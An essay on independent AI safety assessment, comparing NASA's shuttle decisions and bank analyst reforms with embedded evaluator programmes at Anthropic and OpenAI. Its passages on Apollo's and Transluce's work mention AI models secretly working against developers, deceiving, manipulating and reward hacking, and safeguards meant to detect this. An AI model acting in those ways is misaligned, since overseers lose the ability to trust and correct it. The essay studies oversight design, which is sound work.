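The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision for years, doubts that the managers knowingly gambled with lives. In her account, NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept seal damage as normal because earlier shuttles had survived it. If she is right, moving the assessors to another department would not have been enough, because they might have shared the same assumption. They would also have needed a fixed standard that required them to explain each exception.

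Columbia was lost in 2003 after a piece of foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers cancelled the requests. The accident investigators found that the engineers had again had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, this time without the images they needed.

The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would set NASA's technical requirements and approve every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or budget. Neither OpenAI's advisory group nor Anthropic's officer meets that standard, because the leaders who fill these roles also share responsibility for the company's commercial success.

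### What happened when banks separated their analysts

In the 1990s, large American banks employed analysts to advise investors on companies' shares, while other staff earned fees by helping the same companies sell those shares. A bank that published a bad rating could lose the company's business. Investigators found that some analysts had privately ridiculed shares they were recommending to the public.

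In 2003, ten firms agreed to a settlement of about $1.4 billion with US regulators. They had to separate analysts from investment bankers and give the two groups different managers and budgets. Bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay or choose which companies they covered, and a lawyer or compliance officer had to sit in on many conversations between the two groups. The firms also had to buy independent research for their customers.

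*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Ohad Kadan, Leonardo Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compares recommendations from before and after these reforms. Before them, analysts were more likely to be optimistic about a company if their own bank did business with it. Afterwards that difference disappeared, but analysts were still reluctant to publish pessimistic ratings of their bank's clients, and recommendations overall became less informative.

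The reforms therefore reduced one bias, left part of another and may have made the advice less valuable. The researchers couldn't attribute all of this to the settlement, because other rules changed around the same time and many banks switched to simpler rating scales. Still, this is some of the best evidence that separation inside a company can change what assessors report.

AI companies could copy the rules on pay and budgets fairly easily, but copying the physical separation would be riskier. A share analyst who can't talk to the bankers can still read a company's published accounts, but an AI assessor who can't talk to the developers may have almost no written information to rely on.

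### The cost of too much distance

Outside evaluators have often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage inside the company long before anyone outside receives it.

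Apollo points out that the danger depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model. An outsider might test a monitoring system and find that it works, but not learn that staff had left it off for some internal uses, which an employee could quickly tell them.

When METR reviewed a 2025 Anthropic risk report, the company shared existing internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. With this access, METR could check some claims against evidence that the public couldn't see.

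Assessors who work closely with a company may come to share its assumptions, or hesitate to criticise people they see every day. They also need the company's permission to return, so they should have access that managers can't withdraw because of an unwelcome finding. That is difficult to arrange when the company takes part voluntarily.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 15 October it announced the first such team, from METR, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company wanted evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as its staff do, and said they should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

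Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

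That exception soon made a big difference. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

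METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than undisclosed redactions because readers know how incomplete the public case is. They still can't check METR's reasoning, which matters because METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

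Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

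Critics are right that METR lacks the authority to stop a release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and the bank can't remove them. METR can still make a misleading claim harder to sustain, and it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once. The social ties are a reason to want a second evaluator with different ones, but they don't make METR's published objections worthless.

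### Reviewers whom Anthropic's trust approves

Anthropic has a separate process for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand such a review, and the company needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. These reviewers also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there, although friendship and shared offices don't disqualify them.

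These reviewers see the report with almost no redactions. Anthropic asks them to say publicly whether its redactions were reasonable and whether any of the redacted material matters to their disagreements with the company. That would help with the problem METR's report exposed, since readers who can't see the evidence would at least have an independent opinion on whether Anthropic had good reason to withhold it.

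The weakness is that the CEO has normally made the decision by the time reviewers comment. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to complete reviews before the board and the trust consider a report, and says it may require this later.

Reviews are also compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers "highly capable" models (those that cross the threshold for automated research) and withholds information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold, but it didn't base the announcement on its current models, so it's unclear whether the duty applies yet. The trust could settle this by asking for a review.

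### The assessors inside OpenAI

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November, describes a programme with four assessors, each with a limited task.

| Assessor | Task | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with restricted staff contacts |
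| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers one run |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. The review is useful because if those tests are poor, OpenAI's other safety findings may be unreliable too. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, which gives it some protection if the company tries to steer it towards questions unlikely to reveal problems.

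The assessors have less access than employees do. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

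Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer shows some independence, but the possibility of another offer is a conflict of interest that readers need to know about.

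Apollo has negotiated useful rules on publication with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when that information supports a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential.

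The rule on conversations is more worrying. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets OpenAI help decide which of its employees' warnings the public hears.

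### A test from November 2026

On 24 November, eight days after OpenAI announced its programme, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers and employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

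OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

The report is serious evidence of disagreement, but it doesn't establish that either company overruled its assessors. The sources were anonymous, and the article doesn't state how many of them had tested the models. People who talk to journalists may also be more worried than their colleagues. The models were still unreleased, so the companies may have been acting on the doubts.

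If assessors and deciders were credibly separate, outsiders could learn whether the assessors had formally concluded that a model was unsafe, whether executives had accepted that conclusion, and what the company was doing about the model in the meantime. For now, the public has to compare fears voiced anonymously with statements from spokespeople.

Anthropic's policy should eventually produce some of this information. It requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose certain risks significantly greater than those of the models it has already analysed. But Anthropic makes that determination itself, so a disagreement over whether a model qualifies could delay the analysis outsiders need to judge who is right.

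Apollo is studying whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine their developers during internal use, which is close to what the employees fear. But if a worried employee told Apollo about an incident, the rule on conversations would require Apollo to have OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence before telling the public. The arrangement is therefore weakest when staff know something that the company's records don't show.

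### What a credible separation needs

No company can make its assessors completely independent while it pays them and controls the model. These features would still make it much harder for executives to bend a finding or hide it:

- **Protected pay and careers.** People who answer for launch dates or sales should not set assessors' pay, promotion or budget. Lead assessors should not own shares whose value depends on the launch.
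- **Guaranteed time and access.** The company should agree the minimum testing time and the version of the model before it sets a launch date. If it cuts the tests short, the assessors should be free to report that they reached no finding.
- **A complete list of tests.** Assessors should register each important test before running it and report every result, whether it is alarming or reassuring.
- **Someone who can say no.** A board committee or trust with no stake in the launch should see the assessors' findings before the release and have the power to delay it.
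- **Outside checks with the right to publish.** An independent reviewer should see the full evidence and tell the public whether any redaction changes the conclusion.
- **A safe route for dissent.** Any employee should be able to take a concern to the board or an outside assessor without asking a manager.

The last requirement is a written record of the assessors' view, which they should finish and date before the executives decide. It should include the evidence, the remaining uncertainty and any dissent, and nobody who wants the launch should be able to edit it. An executive who disagrees should answer in writing. Companies can publish both documents later with dangerous details redacted.

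Keeping this record takes little work and leaves the decision with the people responsible for it. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both wrote that the shuttle Discovery should not fly, because foam might still break off its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and explained publicly that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and landed safely. The safe landing doesn't prove Griffin was right, but everyone knew what the assessors had advised, who had accepted the risk and why.
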